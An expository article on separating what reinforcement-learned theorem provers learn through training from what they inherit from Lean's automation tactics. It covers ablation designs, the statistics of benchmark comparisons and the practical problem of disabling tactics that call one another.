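# Separating inherited from discovered skill in reinforcement-learned theorem provers by removing automation tactics

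## Provers, tactics and the sources of their skill

A reinforcement-learned theorem prover is a program that gets better at writing mathematical proofs by attempting many of them and learning from the attempts that pass a check. The check is done by a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, HOL Light, HOL4 or Metamath. People write proofs in the assistant's formal language, and a small trusted program verifies them. Most reinforcement-learned provers build proofs from *tactics*, commands that people wrote to make formal proof easier, rather than from elementary logical steps. Some tactics can solve a whole problem on their own. A prover's success may therefore come partly from its training and partly from the skill people built into the tactics, and a benchmark score does not separate the two.

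Much of the recent work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its stated aim was to combine the trustworthiness of a small logical core, called the *kernel*, with the convenience of SMT solvers, which are programs that automatically settle large formulas mixing logic and arithmetic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, which are fully explicit proofs in Lean's underlying logic. Every tactic has to produce such a term, so a faulty tactic can cause a confusing error message but not a false theorem, as the Lean developers point out in their chapter on tactics. This design also makes credit hard to assign, because the kernel accepts or rejects a term without recording how much of it the prover worked out and how much the tactics supplied.

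### One goal, two proofs

A *goal* is a statement still to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic takes a goal and either fails or replaces it with zero or more simpler goals. When no goals remain, the proof is complete.

Take the statement that a + b + c = c + b + a for natural numbers a, b and c. Lean groups sums from the left, so the two sides are (a + b) + c and (c + b) + a, and these are different expressions until something shows them equal. Here are two complete proofs, with the state of the goal after each rewrite in the comments:

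```
example (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  omega

example (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]        -- b + a + c = c + b + a
  rw [Nat.add_comm (b + a) c]  -- c + (b + a) = c + b + a
  rw [Nat.add_assoc]           -- c + (b + a) = c + (b + a)
```

The longer proof uses `rw`, which takes a named equation and replaces an instance of its left side with its right side. The lemma `Nat.add_comm` allows the terms of a sum to be swapped, and `Nat.add_assoc` allows them to be regrouped. A lemma given to a tactic in this way is called a *premise*. Writing the longer proof requires choosing the premises and working out where and in what order to apply them, while the one-word proof requires only knowing that `omega` handles goals of this sort. `rw` is a *basic tactic*, which makes a small, predictable step. `omega` is an *automation tactic*, which runs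 its own search or decision procedure and can close a goal in a single call.

Even the longer proof uses a little automation. After the last rewrite the two sides are identical, and `rw` then tries `rfl`, which closes such equations. The Lean tactic reference also lists `rewrite`, which leaves this last step to the user. Another listed tactic, `ac_rfl`, closes rearranged sums in one call, so `omega` is not the only tactic that can prove this goal in one step.

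### What the automation tactics do

The `simp` tactic simplifies a goal using a database of equations. As the Lean community's guide explains, it replaces left sides with right sides until no equation applies. If the result is plainly true, `simp` closes the goal, and otherwise it leaves a simpler one. Library authors choose which lemmas go into the default database, and the Lean developers regard that choice as part of a library's design. A call to `simp` therefore relies on many small human judgements about which form of an expression is simpler.

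`omega` closes goals about integers and natural numbers built from addition, comparison, and multiplication or division by fixed numbers. According to Lean's documentation of the code, it gathers the available facts, turns them into linear constraints over the integers, and tries to derive a contradiction. In the example, the negated goal is that a + b + c differs from c + b + a. Both expressions have coefficient 1 on each variable, so their difference is 0, which contradicts the negated goal. `omega` cannot handle products of two variables because it treats such a product as a single unknown, as Kim Morrison explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024).

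`linarith` does a similar job for linear inequalities over ordered number systems such as the rationals. The Lean community's tactic list gives an example with three assumptions: 2x < 3y, −4x + 2z < 0 and 12y − 4z < 0. Multiplying them by 4, 2 and 1 respectively and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves the contradiction 0 < 0. `linarith` finds such multipliers automatically. In theory it proves every true statement of linear arithmetic over the rationals, but it can miss some over the integers.

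`aesop` is a general search tactic that works best on goals that require unfolding definitions and applying routine logical rules. Song, Yang and Anandkumar (2024) describe it in *Lean Copilot* as a best-first search that keeps a tree of goals, repeatedly picks the most promising one and applies tactics from a fixed set of rules. People write these rules in advance and give each risky rule a percentage used to rank it. The performance of `aesop` depends heavily on the rule set.

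A *hammer* sends the goal and a selection of premises to automatic provers outside the proof assistant, then rebuilds inside the assistant any proof they find. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (2026) evaluates a new hammer built on the automatic prover Vampire. For each theorem, every tool received the premises of the original proof and had 10 seconds. The hammer, `aesop`, `grind` (a newer automation tactic), a stronger form of `simp` and two tools based on the prover Duper together proved 124,854 theorems. The older tools proved 103,696 of these, and only the new hammer proved the remaining 21,158. Automation can therefore prove many theorems without a language model, but the premises in this test came from finished proofs, and choosing a few useful lemmas from a large library is often the hard part.

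The difference between basic and automation tactics is also a matter of degree. Fan and DeDeo (2026), in *Ablation and the Meno*, sort Lean's tactics into five levels. The first level includes `apply` and `intro`, the second `rw`, the third `simp` and other normalising tactics, and the fourth decision procedures and search tactics such as `omega`, `linarith` and `grind`. The fifth contains tactics for particular fields, such as one that proves functions continuous. An experimenter who wants to remove "the automation" has to choose a cutoff on this scale.

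### The training loop

Training starts from a model and a set of formal statements. The model proposes either one tactic at a time, with a search procedure exploring the continuations, or a whole proof. The proof assistant runs the proposal. Methods differ in what they do with accepted proofs.

In *expert iteration*, the model attempts unsolved problems, the developers fine-tune it on the proofs that pass verification, and the improved model tries again. Yang, Poesia and colleagues reviewed this approach in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) and reported that the gains tend to shrink after a few rounds.

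Other systems turn the checker's verdict directly into a reward. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, start from a common version of this. The model writes a group of proofs for the same statement, and each proof i gets a reward r_i of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The training then computes an advantage for each proof:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

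Suppose the model makes four attempts and one passes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation over the four is about 0.43, so the accepted proof has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the wording of the accepted proof more likely and that of the others less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the verdicts provide no training signal. This kind of reward can only strengthen proofs that the model already produces occasionally, which is one reason the model's starting point matters.

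Kim and Yun add a finer signal that scores each tactic. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and all those after it get another.

Neither signal favours three rewrites over one call to `omega`, since both proofs of the little sum pass and earn full reward. If anything, training probably favours automation, because a single word offers fewer chances for a mistake than three exact lemma names, so the short version will succeed more often when a model samples both. That is good behaviour for someone who wants theorems proved, but a rising success rate during training may partly reflect a model learning to use `omega`.

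### Inherited and discovered skill

People supply provers with a lemma library as well as tactics. Mathlib, Lean's main library, held over 189,000 theorems by February 2025, according to Song and colleagues' count, and a prover can use any of them without proving it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 all improve by building on their own successful proofs, but *TaoBench* (2026) points out that their training pipelines rely largely on Mathlib's way of formalising mathematics.

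Yang and colleagues note that the network inside a prover often also learns from human-written proofs before reinforcement learning begins. Pretraining comes even earlier, and they report that GPT-f, an early language-model prover, gained substantially from pretraining on informal mathematics from the web. Provers can also get help during use. The prover in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) is given a standing instruction that lists the tactics it should know, including `simp`, `omega`, `linarith` and `aesop`.

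*Inherited skill* is success that comes from the human-made tactics, lemma library, proofs and pretraining text. *Discovered skill* is success that appears only through the prover's own training by trial and verification.

By these definitions, a learned skill can be inherited rather than discovered. Song and colleagues tested `aesop` on exercises from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* and found that it automated 40.1% of the proof steps on average. Adding a language model's suggestions to `aesop`'s rules at each goal raised the figure to 74.2%. The 34-point gain came from a neural network trained on human proofs without reinforcement learning, so all of it counts as inherited.

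Comparing a prover before and after reinforcement learning comes closer to isolating discovered skill. Kim and Yun re-ran two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 prover, on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the version trained only to imitate example proofs solved 46.2%, and the version further trained with reinforcement learning solved 48%. The prover therefore had most of its ability before reinforcement learning started. The 1.8-point gain is an imperfect measure of discovery because it could include better use of automation tactics, and it leaves out anything earlier models found by trial and error if their proofs were among the examples.

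### Why the line is not sharp

Suppose a prover has to show that 2ab ≤ a² + b² for real numbers a and b. `linarith` fails on its own because it works with linear facts and doesn't generate facts about squares. But it accepts extra facts as arguments. If a user supplies a proof that a² − 2ab + b² is at least 0, the problem becomes linear in the three unknowns a², ab and b², and `linarith` can prove it.

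The procedure inside `linarith` is inherited. The mathematical idea is to supply the fact that (a − b)² cannot be negative, and that idea came from whatever called the tactic. A prover that had never seen the trick and found it after thousands of failed attempts would have discovered something real, even though a human-made tactic did the algebra, but its proof would contain the same line as one from a prover that had read the trick in hundreds of human proofs. An experimenter cannot tell from the finished proof which of these happened, and so has to compare provers that differ in what they had available.

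The same holds for choices that look more mechanical, such as cutting a hard goal into pieces that `omega` can prove. This takes judgement, which training may well improve. Conversely, a proof that uses only basic tactics can still rely on inherited skill. A model may pick `Nat.add_comm` because Mathlib was in its training data, and the basic tactics themselves contain some human methods. For example, `cases` splits a goal into cases and automatically detects and closes the impossible ones.

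### What "from scratch" can mean

AlphaProof trained itself to prove statements in Lean, but it started from a language model that had already absorbed a large amount of human text. Like other developers of provers, Google DeepMind (2024) presents its system as self-taught, saying that it "trains itself". According to the same announcement, AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier mastered board games through self-play. Together with a companion system for geometry, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

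Starting from random weights and withholding all human proofs would remove what a prover inherits from pretraining and those proofs, but not the human knowledge built into its tactics. Yang and colleagues compare formal proof to chess and Go, which also have fixed rules and legal moves. A legal move in Go places one stone, and the rules don't indicate which placements are good. In Lean, however, a single legal move can be `omega`, which runs a method that people devised and programmed for solving systems of integer constraints. Polu, Han and Sutskever made a similar point about tactics in general in an early OpenAI post on olympiad problems, describing them as search procedures that produce low-level proofs from higher-level instructions.

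A prover that began with no human proofs but may call `omega` has learned without human examples, but it still relies on an arithmetic procedure that people wrote. The more its available actions draw on human methods, the weaker the claim that it learned "from scratch" or "without human knowledge". This also matters in practice, because a prover whose strength lies mostly in `omega` and `linarith` has few other ways to prove theorems in a branch of mathematics for which nobody has yet written tactics.

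## What each comparison measures

Researchers can try to separate the effect of a prover's training from the effect of its tactics with four kinds of measurement. The *automation-alone baseline* is the share of goals that automation tactics close without a trained model choosing steps. A *test-time ablation* disables chosen tactics in a trained prover. A *retraining ablation* disables the same tactics from the start of training. A *minimal environment* is a proof system that offers only basic steps, so a prover trained in it has no automation to disable. These measurements can give very different impressions of the same training method.

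### Automation without a model

The baseline is the easiest to measure. In *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) replaced the human proofs of 251 Mathlib theorems with a single call to `aesop` each and allowed 60 seconds. `aesop` proved 13 theorems, or about 5%. These included ten of the 50 theorems whose library proofs avoid the axiom of choice, a principle that lets a proof select an object without describing it, but only three of the other 201. A baseline from one set of theorems is therefore a poor guide to another, and a prover's score on competition problems needs a baseline from the same problems.

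Mendoza-Smith then added ReProver, a neural network that suggests tactics. The combined system tried ReProver's eight best first steps for each theorem and ran `aesop` on any goals that remained after each step. It proved 20 theorems. Extra attempts alone might have produced some of this improvement, so Mendoza-Smith repeated the run using suggestions that ReProver had made for a different theorem. This run proved only five theorems, fewer than `aesop` alone, presumably because an irrelevant first step often makes the goal harder to prove. ReProver's suggestions apparently helped because they suited the theorem.

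The baseline tends to understate how much automation contributes inside a full prover. If a theorem needs induction before `simp` can close the resulting cases, `simp` alone fails and the theorem doesn't count towards the baseline, even though `simp` can close those cases once a model supplies the induction.

### When model and automation solve the same theorems

Subtracting the baseline from a prover's score doesn't give the model's contribution, because the model and the automation may solve many of the same theorems. An early experiment in Coq, another proof assistant, illustrates this. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) introduced CoqGym, a collection of 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 projects, and ASTactic, a network trained only to imitate those proofs. Everything ASTactic learned was therefore inherited skill.

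Yang and Deng tested their prover, ASTactic, on 13,137 theorems from projects excluded from its training data, with limits of 300 tactics and ten minutes per theorem. They also tested Coq's built-in automation and a hammer that called four external provers at once.

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Best built-in automation tactic tested (`easy`) | 4.9% |
| Hammer, 20-second limit | 17.8% |
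| Hammer, 10-minute limit | 24.8% |
| ASTactic | 12.2% |
| ASTactic and hammer together | 30.0% |

The scores of ASTactic and the slower hammer add up to 37.0%, but the two combined proved only 30.0% of the theorems. If the combined run had proved exactly the theorems that at least one of them could prove alone, both would be able to prove 7.0% of the theorems, and only ASTactic would be able to prove another 5.2%.

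The combined run, however, could also prove theorems that neither method could prove alone. At each goal it tried the hammer first, and if the hammer failed, it used ASTactic to break the goal into simpler ones and tried again. Assuming that it also proved every theorem that either method proved alone, the true overlap between the two methods was at least 7.0 points, so the hammer could prove more than half of the theorems that ASTactic proved.

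ASTactic's apparent contribution also depends on how long the hammer runs. The combined score is 5.2 points above the hammer's ten-minute score and 12.2 points above its 20-second score. ASTactic's own score includes some automation, because the tactics it can write include `auto`, `omega`, `lia` and `ring`. Yang and Deng report no run without these tactics.

### Counting automation inside proofs

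Researchers can also count the goals that automation closed in successful proofs. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses a more refined measure, which scores each Lean tactic by its level of automation and averages the scores over a proof's tactics. Adding this average to the training reward led to slightly worse results than rewarding only success and failure. The average could still be used to describe how automated a trained prover's proofs are.

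A count of tactics shows which ones a prover used, which may differ from the ones it needed. One CoqGym theorem states that (r₁ − r₂)r₃ = r₁r₃ − r₂r₃ for real numbers. The human proof has four small steps, including a rewrite and the application of a named lemma. ASTactic's proof introduces the variables and then calls `ring`, which settles algebraic identities. A count would record `ring` as closing the goal, although the four steps in the human proof would also have worked. To find out whether the prover could have found those steps, someone has to remove `ring`.

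### A notation for taking automation away

S(train, test) is the percentage of a benchmark that a prover solves, where the two arguments show whether automation was on or off during training and testing. For example, S(on, off) is the score of a prover trained with automation and tested without it. The *untrained prover* is the model before reinforcement learning, run with the same search procedure, and it scores U(on) with automation and U(off) without it. It may already have learned a lot from pretraining.

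A test-time ablation compares S(on, on) with S(on, off), and a retraining ablation compares S(on, on) with S(off, off). A minimal environment provides only S(off, off) and U(off), since it has no automation to switch on. The remaining score, S(off, on), is for a prover that first gets automation at test time. The prover can benefit from automation if its search procedure tries the automation tactics at every goal, or if the model knows them from pretraining.

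Here is an invented example, in percentages of problems solved:

| | Tested with automation | Tested without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with automation | 60 | 15 |
| Trained without automation | 50 | 35 |
| Untrained | 20 | 2 |

The two drops are:

Test-time drop = S(on, on) − S(on, off) = 60 − 15 = 45

Retraining drop = S(on, on) − S(off, off) = 60 − 35 = 25

The training method reaches 35% when automation is removed during both training and testing, S(off, off), but 15% when it is removed only at test time, S(on, off). Someone who ran only the test-time ablation might therefore underestimate what the method can learn without automation by 20 points.

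The training gains come from comparing each trained prover with the untrained one in the same environment:

Gain with automation = S(on, on) − U(on) = 60 − 20 = 40

Gain without automation = S(off, off) − U(off) = 35 − 2 = 33

The method can evidently teach a prover a good deal about working with basic tactics, but the prover trained with automation may not have learned the same things. Without automation, it solves 15% of the problems, only 13 points more than the untrained prover. Much of its training may have gone into setting up goals for `omega`, a real skill that is of little use when `omega` is removed.

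There is no unique way to divide the 60 points between training and automation. Automation raises the untrained prover's score by 18 points, from 2 to 20. After training, a prover that had automation throughout scores 25 points higher than one that never had it. The extra 7 points arise only when training and automation are combined, so any rule for assigning them to one or the other would be arbitrary.

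Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, dealt with a similar problem in models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. They tested the models throughout training, with and without the cropping tool. They then split the total gain into the gain that also appeared without the tool and the change in the tool's advantage. In the notation used here:

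S(on, on) − U(on) = [S(on, off) − U(off)] + [change in the gap between on and off]

For the invented prover, this gives 40 = 13 + 27. Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their two models also appeared without the tool. Training mainly reduced the errors the tool caused, and did little to help the models use it to correct mistakes. Because they compared the same model under two conditions, their split measures what that model acquired, not what it would have learned if it had trained without the tool. In the invented example, training without the tool would have produced a gain of 33 points rather than 13.

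Ma and colleagues also show that a drop is a net figure, by separately counting the problems that a model solves only with the tool and those that it solves only without it. Automation can also hurt a prover, for instance when a slow call uses up the time limit. A test-time drop of 45 points could therefore mean that the prover lost 45% of the problems and gained none, or that it lost 48% and gained 3%.

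### Reliance and need

The test-time drop measures how much a particular prover relies on automation, while the retraining drop measures how much the training method depends on it. The test-time drop is more relevant to a mathematician who wants to use an existing prover in a field with no specialised tactics. The retraining drop bears on whether trial and verification can discover a skill that people usually supply.

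Removing information only at test time can lower accuracy much more than removing it during training as well. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) studied a network that classified photographs with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels held most of the necessary information, but the original network had never had to classify such images.

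A common way to measure how much a model depends on one input is to shuffle that input's values among the test cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain that if the inputs are related, shuffling produces combinations absent from the training data, such as pregnant men, and the measured drop in performance partly reflects the model's poor predictions for these cases. In their simulations with random forests and neural networks, shuffling made two strongly correlated inputs look more important than other inputs with the same true effect. They recommend methods such as removing the input and refitting the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the criticism and propose alternatives that keep the altered inputs realistic.

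Retraining has its own weakness because it produces a different model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that when remove-and-retrain scores are used to judge explanations of image classifiers, simple processing such as blurring could improve an explanation's score without adding any information about the original classifier. The equivalent mistake for provers would be to treat S(off, off) as a fact about the prover that trained with automation, because a retrained prover may find basic proofs that the original never learned.

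A small drop in score can also mislead. Hooker and colleagues warn that removing redundant inputs one at a time may have no effect until the last is gone. Many Lean tactics overlap in this way, so if an experimenter disables `omega` but leaves `grind` and `linarith`, a prover may switch to those. Removing tactics in stages, perhaps by the five levels that Fan and DeDeo propose, would show where the score starts to fall.

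A ban may also have little effect because the prover rarely needed the banned tactics. Fan and DeDeo had an agent called Meno, built on general-purpose language models, prove three theorems repeatedly, with and without tactics that use the axiom of choice. Meno's proofs under the ban were often close to its unrestricted proofs by the researchers' measure of similarity. Fan and DeDeo suggest this is partly because many of the unrestricted proofs already avoided the axiom.

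### What else changes when automation goes

Disabling a tactic has several effects besides the intended one of limiting the prover's methods, even if the ban works perfectly. The next section covers how to enforce a ban.

Removing automation tactics makes proofs longer. Suppose `omega` closes a goal in one step and the shortest proof with basic tactics takes three. With 50 choices at each step, there are 50 one-step candidates but 50³ = 125,000 three-step ones. A search limited to 300 tactics, as in CoqGym, could try every one-step candidate but only a tiny fraction of the three-step ones. Good training reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model that picks the right tactic half the time completes a one-step proof in 50% of attempts and a three-step proof in only 12.5%, even though its accuracy at each step is the same. In CoqGym, ASTactic's proofs averaged 6.0 steps, while the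 human proofs of the test theorems averaged 12.5, which suggests that ASTactic mostly proved theorems with short proofs.

An experimenter can control for length by measuring each condition at several budgets. If the prover without automation nearly catches up when it gets ten times as many attempts, most of the drop came from the longer search. Budgets should count both tactics and computing time, because a single call to `omega` may do more work than many rewrites. The search should also be tuned separately for each condition, or the comparison may favour whichever condition suits the default settings. ASTactic's success rate, for example, fell from 12.2% to 11.7% when it considered 25 candidate tactics per step instead of 20, probably because the search stayed too long in unpromising branches.

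A test-time ban also puts the prover in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned to call `omega` will keep calling it, wasting attempts if the calls fail. One remedy is *masking*, which sets the probability of each banned tactic to zero and rescales the rest. If a model gives `omega` a probability of 80% and the right rewrite 5%, masking `omega` raises the rewrite to 25%. Masking is harder for a model that writes a whole proof as text, but the experimenter can at least tell it which tactics are unavailable. Meno learned about its restrictions from its exchanges with Lean.

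Masking doesn't give the prover practice with goals it used to leave to automation. A short period of extra training without automation would help show how much this lack of practice matters. If the hypothetical prover's score rose quickly from 15% towards 35%, the low score would mostly reflect unfamiliarity with those goals.

Retraining avoids the unfamiliarity but makes early rewards rarer. Under the usual reward, a group of attempts that all fail provides no signal. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, about 83% of groups will contain at least one proof when each attempt has a 20% chance of success, but only about 15% will when the chance is 2%. A retrained prover may therefore score badly because it found too few proofs early in training, even if the same method could have taught it the skill from a better starting point.

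Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, provide a clear example from a simple strategy game. Their agents earned points by collecting resources. Some agents trained with a mask that ruled out selecting or attacking anything except valid units, and Huang and Ontañón then tested them with and without it. Other agents trained without the mask, under various penalties for invalid moves. The table gives average scores, using the best of the penalties for each map:

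| Map size | Mask in training and test | Mask in training only | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

On the smallest map, agents that trained without the mask did better than agents that lost it at the test, as in the invented example, but on the larger maps they did worse. A random choice picks a usable unit one time in 8 on the smallest map but only one time in 288 on the largest, so agents training there without the mask hardly ever reached a reward. Agents that had trained with the mask kept a good part of their skill after losing it. The comparison with provers is loose, because a mask removes bad options while an automation tactic adds a powerful one. Still, the result shows that S(on, off) can exceed S(off, off), and that a poor retraining result doesn't prove that a skill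 depends permanently on the aid.

Starting with easier problems can make early rewards more frequent. Learning curves show whether a prover was still improving when training stopped. An experimenter could also compare provers after equal numbers of successful proofs, as well as after equal amounts of computing.

How a ban is enforced during training can also distort S(off, on). *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that learn to avoid an action in situations where it is invalid. The network's shared features carry this avoidance over to situations the agent has not yet visited, including ones where the action would be valid. By the same logic, a prover that learns from thousands of rejected calls to `omega` may avoid `omega` even after it becomes available again. Masking the tactic throughout training should prevent this.

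Pretraining is harder to deal with because banning tactics does not remove what a model has already learned from human proofs, so the table includes the untrained prover. If S(off, off) is 35 and U(off) is 2, the model could solve almost nothing without automation before reinforcement learning. If U(off) were 30, most of the 35 points would be inherited.

Subtracting U(off) removes only what pretraining provides immediately. Pretraining may also help the prover learn faster, and the 33-point gain includes any such help. Starting from random weights would remove it but make early rewards even rarer. A tactic ban also leaves the lemma library available, so a prover might replace a call to automation with a library lemma that already states the result. Fan and DeDeo restricted Meno to a list of permitted lemmas to stop it from citing Mathlib's versions of its three theorems.

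### How large a difference has to be

The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, so chance can easily produce differences of several points. If a prover solves a proportion p of n problems in one attempt each, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 244, the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 6 points either way. This calculation treats the problems as a sample from a larger population of similar problems, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends when the aim is to measure an underlying skill. If two provers both score near 50% and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so their scores must differ by almost 9 points to be significant at the 5% level.

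The drops of 45 and 25 points in the invented example would easily pass this test, but the 7-point difference between the training gains would not. That difference combines four scores, and its standard error on 244 problems would be about 5 points, so it could well be due to chance.

A paired comparison is usually more sensitive because it takes into account that both provers attempted the same problems. For pass/fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test, which considers only the problems that exactly one prover solved. Suppose two provers attempt 244 problems, and the first solves 20 that the second misses, while the second solves 8 that the first misses. The first then leads by 12 problems, or 4.9 percentage points, which would not be statistically significant in an unpaired test if both scores were near 50%. But if the provers were equally good, each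 of the 28 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only about 4% of the time.

Repeated attempts make a comparison more reliable, because a prover that samples its proofs may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of problems. For 164 questions and scores near 50%, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one answer per question, or by 8 points in a paired test. With pairing and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough for typical pairs of models.

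Miller gives a formula for planning experiments. Under his example assumptions about how much difficulty varies, a paired test on 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. For 244 problems, the same assumptions put these differences at about 12 and 7 points. Removing a single tactic may well have a smaller effect than these.

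Repeating the same benchmark doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 244 problems. In one comparison by Kim and Yun, a prover trained with the ordinary pass-or-fail reward scored 55.7% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and provers trained with three versions of their tactic-level reward scored between 57.0% and 57.7%. The reported spreads between runs were 1 point or less. These gains may be real, but the spreads don't show whether they would hold on another 244 problems of the same kind.

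A retraining ablation has a further source of noise, since two training runs from the same starting model can produce provers of different strength. Testing on more problems or allowing more attempts per problem won't reveal this variation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, and Huang and Ontañón averaged over four training runs. Repeating the training of a large prover multiplies the most compute-intensive part of the experiment, but with only one run per condition, a drop of a few points in the retrained prover could reflect a lucky run with automation or an unlucky one without it.

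## Disabling a tactic in Lean and checking that it stays disabled

The simplest way to disable a tactic is to reject every proof that contains its name. This often fails in Lean because tactics call one another. Imperial College London's *norm_num*, a page of student notes, describes `norm_num` as a tactic for calculations with particular numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The tactic can also prove that x + 0 = x for a real number x, because it calls `simp` internally. A prover that may not write `simp` can therefore get some of the same simplification by writing `norm_num`.

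An experimenter has to decide which procedures to remove, find and disable every tactic that runs them, and check that no proof still uses those procedures.

### Tactics that call other tactics

In *Aesop*, the developer's guide to that tactic, Limperg uses the single word `aesop` to prove that a non-empty list is still non-empty after another list is added to its end. The variant `aesop?` prints the four steps behind the proof. The first names the assumption that the list is non-empty, and the second splits the list into its first element and the rest. `simp_all`, a stronger form of `simp` that simplifies the goal and the assumptions together, then rewrites the goal, and `apply` finishes the proof. By default, `aesop` simplifies every goal in this way before trying its other rules. Users can also register any tactic, including `linarith`, as an `aesop` rule. Mathlib's `continuity` and `measurability`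 tactics are special versions of `aesop`, so banning the name `aesop` would not disable them.

`linarith` relies on another tactic to check its result. For the three inequalities in the earlier example, it finds the multipliers 4, 2 and 1, and then needs a proof that

4(2x − 3y) + 2(−4x + 2z) + (12y − 4z) = 0

According to Mathlib's documentation, `linarith` passes this equation to a separate tactic, typically `ring`, which proves algebraic identities. Disabling `ring` could also break `linarith`, unless the experimenter chooses a different tactic for this step.

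`nlinarith` adds extra facts to the problem and then runs `linarith`. Leni Aniva looked up the code and reported in the Lean community's chat archive that it adds t² ≥ 0 for every square t² in the problem, along with the products of pairs of inequalities. For the earlier statement 2ab ≤ a² + b², it would add a² ≥ 0 and b² ≥ 0. Neither rule produces the useful fact, (a − b)² ≥ 0, so the prover still has to supply it.

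`grind` has its own procedures for integer arithmetic, linear inequalities and algebraic identities, so it can still prove many of the goals that `omega`, `linarith` and `ring` prove when all three are banned. Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics* documents a switch to turn off each procedure: `grind -lia`, `grind -linarith` and `grind -ring`. According to the same file, the developers are moving `grind` from `simp` to a separate simplifier called `Sym.simp`, so the effect of a `simp` ban on `grind` may depend on the version of Lean.

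The table summarises the documented dependencies. Core tactics come with Lean and remain available without Mathlib.

| Tactic | Comes with | What it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `simp` | Core | Tagged equations and built-in calculation with numbers |
| `simp_all` | Core | Repeated simplification of goal and assumptions |
| `omega` | Core | Its own integer arithmetic procedure |
| `decide` | Core | A yes-or-no computation for the statement |
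| `grind` | Core | Its own simplifier, search, arithmetic and algebra |
| `lia`, `grobner` | Core | `grind` with a single solver switched on |
| `norm_num` | Mathlib | `simp`, extended with numerical calculation |
| `linarith` | Mathlib | Its own search for multipliers, then usually `ring` |
| `nlinarith` | Mathlib | Extra facts about squares and products, then `linarith` |
| `positivity` | Mathlib | Rules for signs, with `norm_num` for numerical bounds |
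| `aesop` | Separate package | `simp_all` and any tactics registered as rules |

Automation can also run when the proof contains no tactic. The notation `arr[i]` refers to entry i of an array, and Lean needs a proof that i is within bounds. According to the Lean tactic list, Lean first looks for this fact among the assumptions and then tries `simp` (with linear arithmetic) and `omega`. A theorem about arrays may therefore use `omega` before the prover has written anything.

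Some tactics that look basic also end with a small search. For example, `exists`, which proves that something exists by supplying an example, finishes by trying `trivial`. The Lean community's *Automation* page shows how one line of code can make `trivial` call `simp`, so what a permitted tactic does can depend on what else a file has loaded.

### Ways to enforce a ban

Rejecting proofs by their text works with any prover, but which proofs are rejected depends on how the filter matches names. A search for the whole word `simp` misses `simpa` and `simp_all`. A search for `simp` anywhere in a name catches both but also rejects `dsimp`, which uses only equations that hold by definition. A list of banned names can also become outdated as new versions of Lean add tactics. A list from before August 2025 would miss `grind`, which de Moura dates to Lean 4.22, released that month.

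A list of permitted tactics is safer because anything missing from it fails. Mathlib's *All tactics* is a useful starting point because it covers every tactic known in Mathlib, whichever package defines it. *出力制約と表記正規化によるLLM形式証明のタクティク選択評価* (門谷, 神野 and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study of how language models choose tactics, used a list of eight permitted names. Its filter deleted or cut off anything else in the model's output before Lean checked it. For an ablation, rejecting the whole proof would be better, because deleting a banned step can leave a different proof that happens to pass. The list suited the study's purpose, but it would remove little automation because it included `simp`, `omega` and `exact?`, which searches the library for a lemma that proves the goal.

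A mask that blocks banned tactic names during generation should apply only where a tactic name can begin, because the tokens that spell `omega` can also appear in the name of a lemma. Masking also doesn't block nested calls, so a prover allowed to write `norm_num` can still run `simp` through it.

Another approach is to redefine the tactic so that it always fails, using Lean's `fail` tactic. The `macro_rules` command can attach new behaviour to an existing name, but it adds an alternative without removing the original, which is how people extend `trivial`. If someone redefines `simp` as `fail` in this way, Lean may try the new version first and, when that fails, run the original. Even a working override blocks only calls made through the tactic's name, and a tactic like `norm_num` can call the simplifier's internal code directly.

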